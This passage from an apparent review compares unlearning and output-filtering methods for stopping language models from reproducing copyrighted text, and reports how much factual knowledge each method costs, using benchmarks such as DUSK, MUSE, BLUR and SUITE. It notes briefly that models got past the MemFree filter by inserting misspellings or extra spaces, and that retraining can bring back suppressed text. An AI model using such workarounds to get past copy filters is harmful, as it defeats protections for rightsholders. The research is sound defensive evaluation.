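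In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) use the retain set to choose which tokens to forget. A token should be forgotten if the model can lose it and still do as well as possible on the retained texts. Checking each token separately would take far too much computation, so they train a simple scoring rule alongside the model. The rule assigns each token a weight based on the model's internal representation of it.

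This criterion comes close to the exclusive-content target. If the rival's report is in the retain set, suppressing "312" should conflict with retaining that report, so the method should spare the number. It would still remove the bridge's 61 years, which no other text mentions. The practical version may fail to spare "312", because its single scoring rule learns general patterns, such as that numbers carry information, and may therefore score "312" and "61" alike.

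KARU (knowledge association reinforcement unlearning), which Xu, Qu and colleagues published on 30 October 2026, is more explicit about its target. In "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", only "Carrie" reveals the fact. The researchers define a knowledge association as the model's prediction at the point where such a word or phrase begins. They found that tokens of this kind make up less than a tenth of the answers on one benchmark and about a sixth on another, so a method that penalises whole answers mostly penalises irrelevant words.

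KARU uses reinforcement learning, rewarding or penalizing the model for answers it writes itself. On questions from the forget set, each token that reveals the fact gets −1, each token of a refusal gets +1, and the rest get 0. On questions from the retain set, the signs are reversed. A second component spreads the model's prediction more evenly at the point where the answer would begin, so that the model doesn't switch to the next most likely name. A third draws more of the retained examples from those closest to the forget set, where the damage is usually worst.

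This method makes the model forget the chosen facts more thoroughly than earlier methods do, though the model's score on neighbouring facts fell from 87.6 to 71.1 in the main test. It also trains the model to refuse questions, which on its own only suppresses knowledge. When asked where Confucius was born, the model replied that it had no training on information about him.

For copyright, the larger difficulty is that these methods target names and details rather than phrasing. Yüce and colleagues treat names, dates and quantities as tokens to remove, and function words and sentence patterns as tokens to keep. KARU finds its targets with a program that recognises names. In the bridge report, it would pick out "Corrin" and "Ruth Ossery" but put no penalty on "like a dropped comb". A developer who wanted to remove the newspaper's expression would need nearly the reverse, with a penalty on the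 comb simile and none on the names. Targeting names suits a novel better, since its author invented them, but a model could lose "Odile Marrant" and still reproduce most of the sentences around the name.

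## Can exact copying be stopped without changing what a model knows?

Each token that a model recites depends on the ones before it, so changing a few tokens can stop the recitation without erasing everything the model learned from the passage. A developer can make those changes by editing the weights, or can leave the weights alone and check the text as the model writes it. Both approaches stop most long exact copies in their designers' own tests. There is less evidence that they preserve facts, because researchers have mostly measured general knowledge and have seldom tested whether models keep the facts in the removed texts.

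### Changing every sixth token

In *Obliviate*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) try to stop a model from reciting a text while leaving it able to discuss the text. Russinovich had earlier co-written *Who's Harry Potter?*, an attempt to remove Rowling's novels from a model altogether.

The developer supplies the text for Obliviate, which does not search for memorised passages itself. The program marks target tokens at a fixed stride. With the stride of five used in the main tests, it skips five tokens, marks the sixth, and repeats. It ignores a target if the model gives that token a probability of 100%, since no other token would then be a sensible replacement.

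Suppose a model has memorised the invented report of the Corrin footbridge and has just written "By breakfast". It might give "312" a probability of 0.90, "300" a probability of 0.04, and "200" and "many" 0.03 each. If "312" is a target, Obliviate removes it, rescales the others to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and trains the model towards those new probabilities. (The real method uses the ten most likely tokens, not four.) At the tokens between targets, a KL penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones. Training stops once the targets are improbable enough.

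The stride doesn't depend on the words' meaning, so it lands on "312" or "households" by chance. If it lands on "312", the model learns to finish the newspaper's sentence with the wrong number, though it might still give the right figure when asked in other words.

Russinovich and Salem tested four models with six to eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families. They first trained each model to recite ten specially made articles of about 380 words. Obliviate then cut the longest matching run from over 360 words to four or five. For passages the models already knew from ten books, nine of which were long out of copyright, the longest run fell to between two and five words. Using a stride of 50, which changes far fewer tokens (about 2%), still cut the longest run in the articles from over 380 tokens to 68.

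Output whose longest matching run of words is short isn't necessarily new text, because an article with every sixth word replaced would also match only in runs of five. The researchers therefore counted how many words would have to change to restore the original. That number rose from five or six to more than 60 in the worst case among many prompts. Restoring a 380-word article with every sixth word replaced would take about 63 changes, so this count alone doesn't rule out near-copying. But overlap in pairs of words also fell sharply, and in one printed example the output turns into something completely different, so wholesale near-copying seems unlikely. Some outputs could still be close enough to the original to be a problem in court.

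The treated models lost little general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, no model's score changed by more than half a percentage point. Russinovich and Salem report losses below 1% on all four of their benchmarks, but their table shows Qwen falling from 73.4% to 71.6% on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. None of the benchmarks includes questions about the ten articles or the ten books, so the scores don't test whether a treated model can still answer questions about Harry Potter, which is an aim of the method.

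### Unlearning only what the model can recite

Models memorise little of most books, so training a model to unlearn a whole book wastes effort and does unnecessary damage. *SUV* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first finds the passages a model can recite, which takes a few minutes per book. It slides a window through the text, prompts the model with the first part of each window, and compares the model's continuation with the real one. If the two are similar enough, it marks the passage for unlearning.

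For each listed passage, the model writes a replacement continuation in a different genre. The researchers then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), the chatbot-training technique that NPO was adapted from, to make the model prefer the replacement to the memorised text. Unlike NPO, this method trains the model on what to write instead.

Two techniques limit the damage to other abilities. The first removes any part of the unlearning gradient that conflicts with the gradient for preserving performance on unrelated text. In a model with only two weights, suppose the preserving gradient is (1, 0) and the unlearning gradient is (−2, 3). Their dot product is −2, and because a negative value means they conflict, the program changes the unlearning gradient to (0, 3). The second technique penalises changes to weights that are not much more important to the memorised passages than to the unrelated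 text. The unrelated text was a sample of 2,048 general instructions with answers, so it would not protect a fact about the Corrin footbridge.

Xu and colleagues applied SUV to Llama 3.1 8B using 500 well-known books, most of them in copyright. They scored similarity from 0 to 1 by how many words the output and the original share in the same order.

| Similarity above | Passages before SUV | Passages after SUV |
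|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5,133 | 1,176 |
| 0.3 | 2,762 | 169 |
| 0.5 | 1,264 | 23 |
| 0.7 | 751 | 6 |

The model's MMLU score fell from 65.4% to 64.6%, and its score on a common-sense test fell from 71.7% to 71.3%. DPO without the two devices would have lowered the MMLU score to 54.9%. But a rightsholder may care most about the worst remaining passage, and the closest match still scored 0.86. In a second version of SUV, which did slightly better on MMLU, the closest match scored 0.98. For CNN news articles, the closest match fell from 0.60 to 0.27, but the average length of the text shared with the original dropped by only 9%.

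Prompted with the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, the original Llama recited the next lines. After SUV, it wrote new sentences, calling the Dursleys "perfectly normal, boring people" who made money from the wizarding world. A model treated with gradient ascent produced a row of commas. The SUV output keeps Rowling's characters but gets her story wrong, since her Dursleys want nothing to do with magic. Neither MMLU nor the common-sense test would detect such an error, so SUV's scores, like Obliviate's, can miss damage to what the model knows about the book.

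### Reciting text and recalling facts

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, suppressed a model's recitation and found that it also lost some of its factual recall.

Their method needs no list of works. It looks for directions in which a layer's weights can change with little effect on the average loss over many texts. Abilities needed for many texts, such as grammar, depend on other directions, in which a small change raises the loss on many texts. Recalling a memorised passage word for word helps with hardly any other text, so it tends to depend on the directions with little average effect. The researchers removed those directions from three layers of OLMo 2 7B.

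The model now recited 3.4% of a set of memorised training passages, down from 99.9%. It kept 95–106% of its former scores on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions about a text supplied in the prompt, but only 74–86% on factual questions it had to answer from memory. Its scores hardly changed for common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the rarest kind, which included the names of companies' chief executives.

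Recitation and rare facts thus seem to depend partly on the same directions in the weights. The edit was much less selective than Obliviate or SUV because it targeted all memorised text at once, so removing a single article may not remove as many facts. But it shows that a model can lose many facts that appear in few texts and still reason as well as before. A steady score on a general benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept those facts, which include most of what a local newspaper reports.

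### Blocking and rewriting the output

An output filter compares what the model writes with a blocklist of protected texts. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes two designs. GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant, checks each suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, against public code and hides the suggestion if there is a match. MemFree checks each token before the model adds it. If the token would complete a sequence on the blocklist, the model has to use its next choice.

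Suppose the newspaper's report on the bridge collapse is on the blocklist, and MemFree blocks any six consecutive words that match it. A user asks when the bridge collapsed. The model begins "It fell into the river at", and its most likely next word is "4:10". But the report contains "fell into the river at 4:10", so MemFree blocks "4:10". The model writes the next most likely word instead, perhaps "4:15", and the answer is false.

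MemFree can also introduce errors into quotations. If the model starts to quote Ruth Ossery's remark, "We've been asking them to close it since March", MemFree rejects "close", the sixth word. The model may then write "shut" instead, which misquotes her. The newspaper could not have objected to either unfiltered answer, since the time is a fact and the remark is Ossery's. A filter that withholds the whole answer would avoid these errors, but the user would get neither the time nor the quotation.

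Requiring a longer match makes such accidents rarer. Ossery's remark and the reporter's description of her come to 106 characters, so a 150-character rule would allow them. But it would also allow "On Tuesday its handrail lay across the cricket pitch like a dropped comb", which is about 70 characters and is the part where the reporter had the most freedom.

MemFree also misses some text it should block. Wei and colleagues found that models tended to bypass it by adding a misspelling, an extra space or a new line, then continuing the protected passage.

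*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents BloomScrub, a filter that rewrites matches. It stores the blocklist in a Bloom filter, a compact table of fingerprints that can detect a listed sequence without holding the text. The table never misses a listed sequence, but it occasionally flags an unlisted one. BloomScrub checks every 25-character stretch of a finished answer and joins overlapping matches. If a match exceeds the permitted length, a second language model receives the matching strings and rewrites the answer. BloomScrub repeats this process until no match exceeds the limit. If it runs out of attempts first, it can refuse to answer. With refusal switched on, no exact match above the limit can reach the user.

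Even this filter can block harmless text. "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" is 62 characters long, so a 50-character limit treats the church's name as a copied passage. The rewriting model may reasonably leave the name unchanged, but the system would then refuse the whole answer. Rewriting also tends to keep the order and structure of the original, and Comline infringed Nikkei's copyright by keeping both while changing the words.

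### CoTaEval and later comparisons

*Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods* also introduced CoTaEval, the first benchmark to compare prompts, filters and unlearning on both copying and retained facts. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B further on CNN articles, gave it the opening of each article, and compared its continuation with the real one on eight measures. A method's win rate is the chance that the model copies less with it than with another method, when the other method, the article and the measure are chosen at random. They also asked the model about facts in the blocked articles and scored its answers by their overlap with the correct ones.

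| Method | Win rate on copying (%) | Score on facts in blocked articles | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.6 | 40.5 | 35.3 |
| Instruction not to copy | 54.1 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| MemFree | 24.8 | 36.2 | 35.3 |
| R-CAD | 41.7 | 40.5 | 35.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained text | 64.1 | 16.9 | 15.8 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 61.4 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
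| Preference optimisation | 66.2 | 28.3 | 33.1 |

The unlearning methods that reduced copying most also lost 30% to 58% of the score on facts. They did about as much damage to facts from CNN articles that nobody asked to block. Instructing the model not to copy worked well on average but occasionally failed completely.

R-CAD's score on facts is misleadingly high, which makes it look like the best compromise in the table. R-CAD finds the blocklist passage closest to the prompt, shows it to the model, and lowers the probability of any token that the passage makes more likely. The questions were too unlike the articles to trigger it, so the score is that of the unprotected model. When the researchers made R-CAD retrieve the right article every time, the score fell to 5.7. An article that reports 312 households without power makes "312" a more likely answer, so R-CAD suppresses it. R-CAD also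 nearly halved the model's speed.

These 2024 figures come from one small, old model and from methods that researchers have since improved. The BloomScrub paper repeated much of the test in 2025 with Llama 3.1 8B trained on 28,000 *New York Times* articles. Without protection, the longest match with a real continuation was 542 characters. R-CAD reduced it to 291, MemFree to 73 and BloomScrub to 54. The score on factual questions was 47.9% without protection, 45.0% with MemFree and 47.8% with BloomScrub. BloomScrub's score is partly due to the test's design, because factual questions have short answers, which a filter for long matches seldom changes. But real users ask short factual questions too, and leaving those answers unchanged fits the purpose of copyright law. For longer continuations, language-model judges rated faithfulness to the original's information at 2.1 out of 5 with BloomScrub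 and 2.2 without it.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) needs no blocklist. It combines an ordinary model with a "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each token, it mixes the two models' probabilities, staying as close as it can to the ordinary model without exceeding a limit on divergence from the safe one. This meets a version of near access-freeness that limits the average divergence. Tokens on which the models agree use almost none of the allowed divergence, and the method saves the rest for later tokens.

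The saving rule could help separate facts from wording. Suppose the allowance is 1 unit of KL divergence per token. If the safe model gives "61" a probability of 0.01 and the ordinary model gives it 0.9, following the ordinary model uses about 3.8 units. The model can therefore state the bridge's age if the previous three tokens used none of their allowance, since it would have 4 units available. Reciting a paragraph in which the safe model gives every token a probability of one in eight would use about 2.1 units per token, so the allowance would soon run out.

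He et al. tested six pairs of models on 16 copyrighted novels. They required each method to close at least 75% of the gap in copying between the ordinary model and the safe one, then measured the share of true claims in generated biographies. With Llama 3.1 70B and a small safe model, 53% of claims were true under Anchored Decoding. TokenSwap, which takes only the probabilities of common words from the safe model, scored 44%, MemFree and R-CAD each scored 37%, and the safe model alone scored 9%. Instructing the model not to copy did not meet the 75% requirement in any pair. Anchored Decoding slowed Llama by a factor of about 1.1.

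These are good results for a method that doesn't need a list of works. But the biographies are unrelated to the novels, so this experiment also doesn't show whether a model keeps the facts in the texts it can no longer copy. CoTaEval and the BloomScrub paper did test this, and their results indicate that filters preserve those facts better than unlearning does.

### Changing the weights or checking the output

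Bogen and colleagues argue that neither approach can guarantee the result people want from it. Deleting a work does not rule out outputs that resemble it, as the CommonCanvas example of Mickey Mouse showed. A model may also produce a deleted phone number because it has learned what phone numbers look like, but it is much less likely to reproduce a deleted page of a novel word for word.

They also point out that a system needs information about a work to recognise copies of it. A filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man must be able to identify him, so its developers have probably trained it on pictures of him. Removing information about Spider-Man from the image generator would then still leave it in the filter, which is part of the same system.

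This objection is weaker for exact text, because BloomScrub's table holds fingerprints rather than readable pages. Someone must still have the text to make the fingerprints, and the filter misses works that nobody has listed. Recognising a retold plot is much harder, since the filter would need information about the plot. Covering more of a novel's protected expression therefore requires the system to keep more of the novel.

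The main argument for changing the weights is that a filter is not included when they are released, so a company that releases its weights has to change them. Xu and colleagues add that attackers can remove a filter. A filter also doesn't address the claim, which the Munich court accepted, that the model itself is a copy, a question Bogen and colleagues deliberately leave aside. A company that keeps its model on its own servers and faces complaints only about outputs has good reason to prefer a filter that rewrites them, since the model loses little or no knowledge.

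Obliviate and SUV change the weights themselves, so the changes remain when the model is copied, but they may not satisfy a court that regards the weights as a copy of the text. Further training can bring back text that a model has stopped reciting, as Liu and colleagues found with Llama 3.1 405B, and the main experiments on Obliviate and SUV did not test for this. Russinovich and Salem did test Obliviate against one deliberate attack, which searches for a short prompt that makes the model output a given sentence. The attack worked no better on the opening of Harry Potter than on reworded sentences the model had never seen, but they claim protection only in ordinary use.

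Obliviate is also designed to preserve the model's predictions for five out of every six tokens, so a 50-token passage contains about eight targets. If training lowered the probability of each target to 0.01 and left the other 42 tokens near certainty, the whole passage would have a probability of about 10<sup>−16</sup>, too low for anyone to obtain it by sampling. But that is at least 100,000 times the probability at which Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues could show that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a passage, so their test could still detect the text in the weights.

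## What happens to shared facts when a document is unlearned?

The tests of Obliviate and SUV measured how much text a model still reproduced, but not whether it retained the facts in that text. Other researchers have tested this by making models unlearn chosen documents and then asking about facts from those documents and related ones. In most of their experiments, the model lost many facts that it should have kept.

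### Erasing the text and the knowledge together

Early benchmarks did not always treat that loss as a fault. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) assumed that the owner of a document might expect an unlearned model to be unable to reproduce the text or answer questions about its content. CoTaEval, from about the same time, instead counted facts from blocked articles as worth keeping.

MUSE uses two collections. One contains BBC news articles from after August 2023, which the researchers randomly split into a part to forget and a part to keep. In the other, the Harry Potter novels are the part to forget and pages from a fan wiki are the part to keep. For each collection, the researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on both parts, applied eight unlearning methods, and compared the results with a model fine-tuned only on the part to keep. They used GPT-4 to write questions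 about the texts and scored the answers with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Scores here run from 0 to 100.

Before unlearning, the news model scored 63.9 on questions about the articles to be forgotten. The retrained model, which was not trained on those articles, still scored 33.1. Some of that must come from facts that the kept articles repeat, and some from the scoring, which gives credit for matching words. One question is about the position that the MP Stuart McDonald had taken, and the correct answer is "The SNP's new treasurer". A wrong guess of "the SNP's new leader" would match most of those words.

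Gradient ascent and NPO, both run without a retain penalty, scored 0 on these questions. A model can score well above 0 without the articles, so these methods removed more than the articles' influence. Both also scored 0 on the articles to be kept, which means they had wrecked the model. Lee and colleagues counted the first result as success because they required only a low score.

How to judge NPO combined with ordinary training on the kept articles depends on what one wants to remove. The overlap between the model's continuations and the forgotten articles fell from 58.4 to 1.2, but the score on questions about those articles fell only from 63.9 to 54.6. By MUSE's standard, the method failed to erase the knowledge, but a developer facing a copyright claim over news would want roughly this result, because the method removed the wording and left most of the facts. However, the score on the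 kept articles also fell, from 55.2 to 40.5. The overlap of 1.2 is also suspiciously low, because the retrained model scored 20.8 just by writing its own continuations in ordinary English. A model that scores 1.2 is probably not writing sensible prose.

More recent results on the same news collection show a similar loss. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) reports that methods that reduced recitation below the retrained model's level also erased much of what the model knew from the kept articles. The paper's own method, SHIFT, preserved 97% of that knowledge.

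### DUSK's 120 professors

Jeung and colleagues built DUSK to separate facts that appear only in the forgotten documents from facts that the kept documents repeat, which MUSE does not do. They had GPT-4 invent 120 professors, each with 20 attributes such as a department, a hobby and an office number, and described them in five documents. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, each time in a different style: a career timeline, a feature story, an interview, a news report or a list. Each document also describes 12 professors who appear in no other document.

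One shared fact is that Professor Tadao Miyashimizu's hobby is Ikebana, Japanese flower arranging. In the timeline he "enjoys the art of Ikebana", and in the feature story he "finds solace in" it. The timeline is the forget set and the other four documents are the retain set, so an ideal method would remove the timeline's phrasing but leave the model able to name the hobby.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on all five documents for five epochs (passes through the data), and trained a second copy on the four retained documents to serve as the retrained model. They then tested nine methods: gradient ascent and NPO, each alone and with either of two retain penalties, plus RMU, task-vector subtraction and TAU. TAU applies gradient ascent to the most heavily memorised texts and then subtracts a task vector. Each method ran until the end of the first epoch in which the score on facts found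 only in the retained documents fell below 70.

The table gives the results for six of the nine methods. All the columns except the last are ROUGE scores.

| Model | Overlap with the forgotten text | Facts only in the forgotten document | Shared facts | Facts only in retained documents | Average of six general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.8 | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
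| Retrained | 35.5 | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 22.5 | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained text | 26.3 | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| NPO | 40.5 | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 44.5 | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Task-vector subtraction | 33.3 | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |
| TAU | 12.5 | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 35.8 |

The retrained model separates shared facts from facts exclusive to the unlearned document almost perfectly, and no unlearning method did nearly as well. Gradient ascent cut the score on shared facts by about half. It also kept some of the exclusive facts, which it was supposed to remove even though copyright does not protect them.

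The gap between the scores on shared and exclusive facts shows how selective a method was. It was 15 points before unlearning and is 93 for the retrained model. Eight of the nine methods widened it only to between 19 and 31 points. The ninth, TAU, removed the original wording most thoroughly but narrowed the gap to 6 points. NPO and RMU kept the most shared facts, but they forgot the least, and both left more of the original wording than the retrained model produces.

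The stopping rule makes some of these comparisons unreliable. Every method runs until it has clearly damaged the retained knowledge, so the table doesn't show how many shared facts would have survived an earlier stop. The researchers also checked the retained-knowledge score only once per epoch, and some methods fell much further below the threshold than others before stopping. NPO stopped at 69.6 and TAU at 50.7. NPO with training on retained text was still at 70 or above after three epochs, then fell to 51.1 in the fourth, when it scored 54.4 on shared facts. Plain NPO's higher shared-facts score of 73.4 may partly reflect its stopping an epoch earlier. Comparing the columns within one row is safer than ranking the methods.

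### Why shared facts fall further

Compared with the retrained model, all nine methods lost more points on shared facts than on facts found only in the retained documents. Gradient ascent lost 48 points on shared facts and 32 on the others, while task-vector subtraction lost 36 and 16. Shared facts had more points to lose because their starting score was 98, compared with 85 for the others. But they also lost a larger percentage of their starting score with every method except RMU, which lost about a quarter of the score on both kinds of fact.

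This is probably because the timeline states the shared facts, so unlearning acts on them directly. It affects facts found only in the retained documents indirectly, through shared weights.

Half of the profiles in DUSK's forget set are about shared professors, whose facts the model should retain after unlearning. According to the paper's appendix, each document describes its own 12 professors in all five styles, which gives 60 profiles, and adds one profile for each of the 60 shared professors.

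Each shared fact has four other versions in the retained documents, but gradient ascent without a retain penalty never trains on them. Adding ordinary training on the retained documents as a penalty raised the score on shared facts from 50.7 to 63.7 after the same number of epochs, but it also raised the score on exclusive facts from 24.3 to 38.2. This penalty weakened the unlearning overall without making it more selective. A KL penalty did slightly better, with scores of 56.2 on shared facts and 24.9 on exclusive facts.

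The five styles are also more alike than they sound. Jeung and colleagues told GPT-4 to build the profiles from the sentences in its question-and-answer list without paraphrasing. The documents therefore share many phrases, which helps explain why the retrained model's overlap with a text it had never seen was as high as 35.5. Gradient ascent reduced the overlap to 22.5, so it was probably suppressing phrases that also appear in the retained documents.

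### Why general tests miss the loss

None of the methods reduced the average score on the six general tests by more than five points. Task-vector subtraction came within half a point of the retrained model on that average, although it lost more than a third of its score on shared facts.

The general tests contain no questions about the professors. One of them, TriviaQA, tests factual recall, but its questions are about well-known subjects that have little in common with the forgotten document, and many other texts support the answers. Gradient ascent lowered its score only from 54.4% to 53.0%. A large drop on a single test can also be missed if only the average is reported. Gradient ascent more than halved the score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 26.8% to 12.5%, while the other scores changed by less than two points.

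Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, also found that methods for removing unwanted content can make a model lose harmless knowledge without any sign of it on standard benchmarks. They call these losses "knowledge holes" and generate new test questions to look for them.

### Forgotten and retained knowledge in one question

A user can also ask about a forgotten subject and something unrelated in the same prompt. BLUR, a benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), tests such prompts. After removing Harry Potter from a model, the researchers asked it in a single prompt what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised and what Iorek Byrnison's kingdom is called in Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials*. The model should still be able to answer the question about Pullman's book.

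Hu and colleagues built these pairs from four existing benchmarks, which cover Harry Potter, TOFU's invented authors, hazardous science and 200 famous people. For the retained question in each pair, they scored how much of the original model's answer the unlearned model reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Forgotten subject | Method | Retained question alone | Retained question paired with a forgotten one |
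|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Harry Potter | NPO | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Hazardous science | Gradient ascent | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Hazardous science | NPO | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Famous people | Gradient ascent | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Famous people | NPO | 0.19 | 0.05 |

These drops probably exaggerate the effect of unlearning. The original model would lose points too if it worded its answer differently in a pair, but the researchers give no score for it on the paired questions. In one of their printed examples, the original model answers a question about Euler's theorem differently when it follows a question about norovirus than when it stands alone.

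The same example suggests that part of the effect is real. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the model gave a garbled but recognisable answer when asked only about Euler's theorem, but didn't answer that question when the norovirus question came first. Similarly, if a developer removed the report on the Corrin footbridge, the model might still be able to explain how engineers inspect bridges, but not when the prompt also mentioned Corrin.

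After unlearning, a single term from the forgotten material can lower a model's accuracy on unrelated questions. Hu and colleagues replaced a wrong option in MMLU's multiple-choice questions with such a term, leaving the correct answer unchanged. For example, they put "Mpro", the name of a viral protein, in a question about algebra. Models treated with gradient ascent or NPO were little affected, but the accuracy of the model treated with RMU fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. The noise that RMU introduces for the forgotten term seems to disrupt how the model handles the rest of the question.

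BLUR also tests whether further training brings the forgotten knowledge back. The researchers trained the unlearned models on short texts that did not contain the answers to the test questions. For Harry Potter, they used a text about the character, a text about wizards and magic in general, or 20 paragraphs of dummy Latin. The text about the character raised the score on forgotten questions from 0.29 to 0.49 after gradient ascent, and from 0.28 to 0.49 after NPO. The text about magic raised both scores to about 0.34, and the dummy Latin made almost no difference. The models must therefore have kept some of the knowledge.

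*Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) reports an even fuller recovery on a test of hazardous knowledge. The original model scored 5.21, NPO reduced this to 0.98, and further training brought it back to 5.01. A newspaper's removed article might therefore partly return when the developer later trains the model on other coverage of the same events. Shared facts that unlearning damaged by accident might return the same way, but BLUR measures only the recovery of forgotten material.

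### Facts at sixteen distances

DUSK classifies facts by the documents that contain them. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead grades them by how close they are to the forgotten topic. Its benchmark, SUITE, uses four real topics that models learned about in their original training: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic, the researchers chose 25 facts to remove.

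Related questions that the model should still answer fall into up to 16 tiers. For the Challenger disaster, the nearest tier covers facts about the space shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. Further tiers cover similar subjects, such as the shuttle Columbia, and then more distant ones, such as other accidents and space missions. Separate questions check whether a method has reacted to a word or sentence pattern instead of the topic. One asks for the depth of the Challenger Deep, part of an ocean trench, and another asks how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.

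A language model judges the answers, which avoids the problems of counting shared words. The test for forgetting is also stricter than DUSK's. Each fact has direct, reversed and indirect questions in many wordings, and it counts as forgotten only if none of these questions elicits it.

Peleg and colleagues removed the four topics one after another. The table gives the percentages for Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over the topics. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained examples. JensUn++, the researchers' own method, trains the model to refuse questions about the forgotten facts.

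| Method | Forgotten facts still recoverable | Nearest tier | Tiers 1–10 | Tiers 11–15 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95.0 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
| GradDiff | 38.0 | 17.3 | 37.2 | 47.0 | 57.2 |
| NPO | 29.0 | 24.0 | 30.9 | 45.4 | 58.2 |
| JensUn++ | 3.0 | 38.7 | 40.1 | 54.6 | 57.8 |

GradDiff lost about 60% of the score on the nearest facts, while its MMLU score dropped by less than a point. On Mistral's Ministral 3 3B, the score on the nearest tier fell from 38.7% to 12.0%, while the MMLU score rose slightly. GradDiff lost a larger share of the score on tiers 11–15 than on tiers 1–10, so the damage does not shrink steadily with distance, possibly because its training included examples from the nearer tiers but none from the farther ones.

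JensUn++ preserved the nearest facts much better, though its refusals may only suppress the forgotten facts. The nearest tier is also small, since Salem has no such tier and the other topics seem to have 25 test questions each. The fall from 44.0% to 38.7% is therefore about four answers.

The training data affected these results as much as the method did. In a separate experiment on the Challenger disaster, Peleg and colleagues left the nearest tier and the questions about words and sentence patterns out of the retained examples. The score on facts about the shuttle itself fell from 44% to zero with four of the six methods, including JensUn++, and to 12% and 16% with the other two. Most methods also made the model sensitive to the word "Challenger". When asked which letter is the first to appear twice in it, the model gave a wrong answer or gibberish after unlearning with every method except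 JensUn++.

With the fuller training data, GradDiff's average over all the retained questions rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% before unlearning. Most other methods also improved, but NPO did not. For a news article, the retain set would therefore need other texts that state the same facts, not just related writing.

SUITE keeps the facts to be retained separate from the facts to be forgotten, so it does not test shared facts in DUSK's sense. Its results are still useful here because they show how far the damage from unlearning spreads when the facts are real rather than invented for the experiment.

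### Real knowledge and larger models

DUSK's exact figures may not carry over to real documents. An invented professor's office number has few links to anything else the model has learned. Each shared fact in DUSK also has exactly four retained versions. In real data, thousands of texts may report a major earthquake, while only one other outlet may report that 312 households in Corrin lost power. DUSK's figures therefore probably overstate the danger to famous facts and may understate the danger to local ones.

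The model in DUSK also learned about the professors in a short round of fine-tuning just before the unlearning. In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) found that models respond differently to unlearning depending on whether they learned the facts in fine-tuning or in original training. Even so, SUITE found heavy losses in knowledge from original training, as did *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) in an experiment with facts about real people. There, most versions of gradient ascent and NPO cut the score for retained and general knowledge from 61.38 to between 21 and 28, while the paper's new method kept it at about 54.

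DUSK scores answers by word overlap, which adds some uncertainty. Its reference answers are a word or short phrase long, so a damaged model that gave the right fact in a full sentence could lose points for the extra words. A score of 50.7 therefore does not mean that the model retained exactly half of the shared facts. But the scoring method is unlikely to explain most of the loss, since SUITE found large losses among the nearest facts without relying on word overlap.

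All the models in DUSK, BLUR and SUITE have fewer than ten billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) tested a somewhat larger model, Qwen3.5-27B. The paper compared unlearning only the target facts with also unlearning supporting facts from which the model could infer them. With the same number of training examples, unlearning both made all five methods forget more thoroughly but lowered all five scores on nearby knowledge. The score fell from 0.857 to 0.745 with gradient ascent, and from 0.924 to 0.891 with NPO combined with training on retained text. At that size, then, thorough forgetting still conflicts with keeping nearby facts.

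Newer methods may resolve some of this conflict, but their designers tend to report results on TOFU and MUSE, not DUSK. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* does test its method, MOX, on what it describes as extremely overlapping data, and finds that it works well. That test draws both the forget set and the retain set from TOFU's original retain set. The two sets are therefore very similar, but unlike DUSK, TOFU does not restate the same facts in different documents, so the test does not show whether MOX can remove one document's sentence about a professor's hobby while preserving the model's knowledge of the hobby.

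## How are the texts to be forgotten chosen?

DUSK and MUSE supply the forget sets, so the unlearning methods have exactly the right text to work on. A rightsholder, however, would name only a song or a book, and the developer would have to find passages for the method to train on in a collection that may contain trillions of tokens. If the developer selects too few passages, the model may still reproduce the work, but selecting too many may remove other people's wording and facts that nobody owns.

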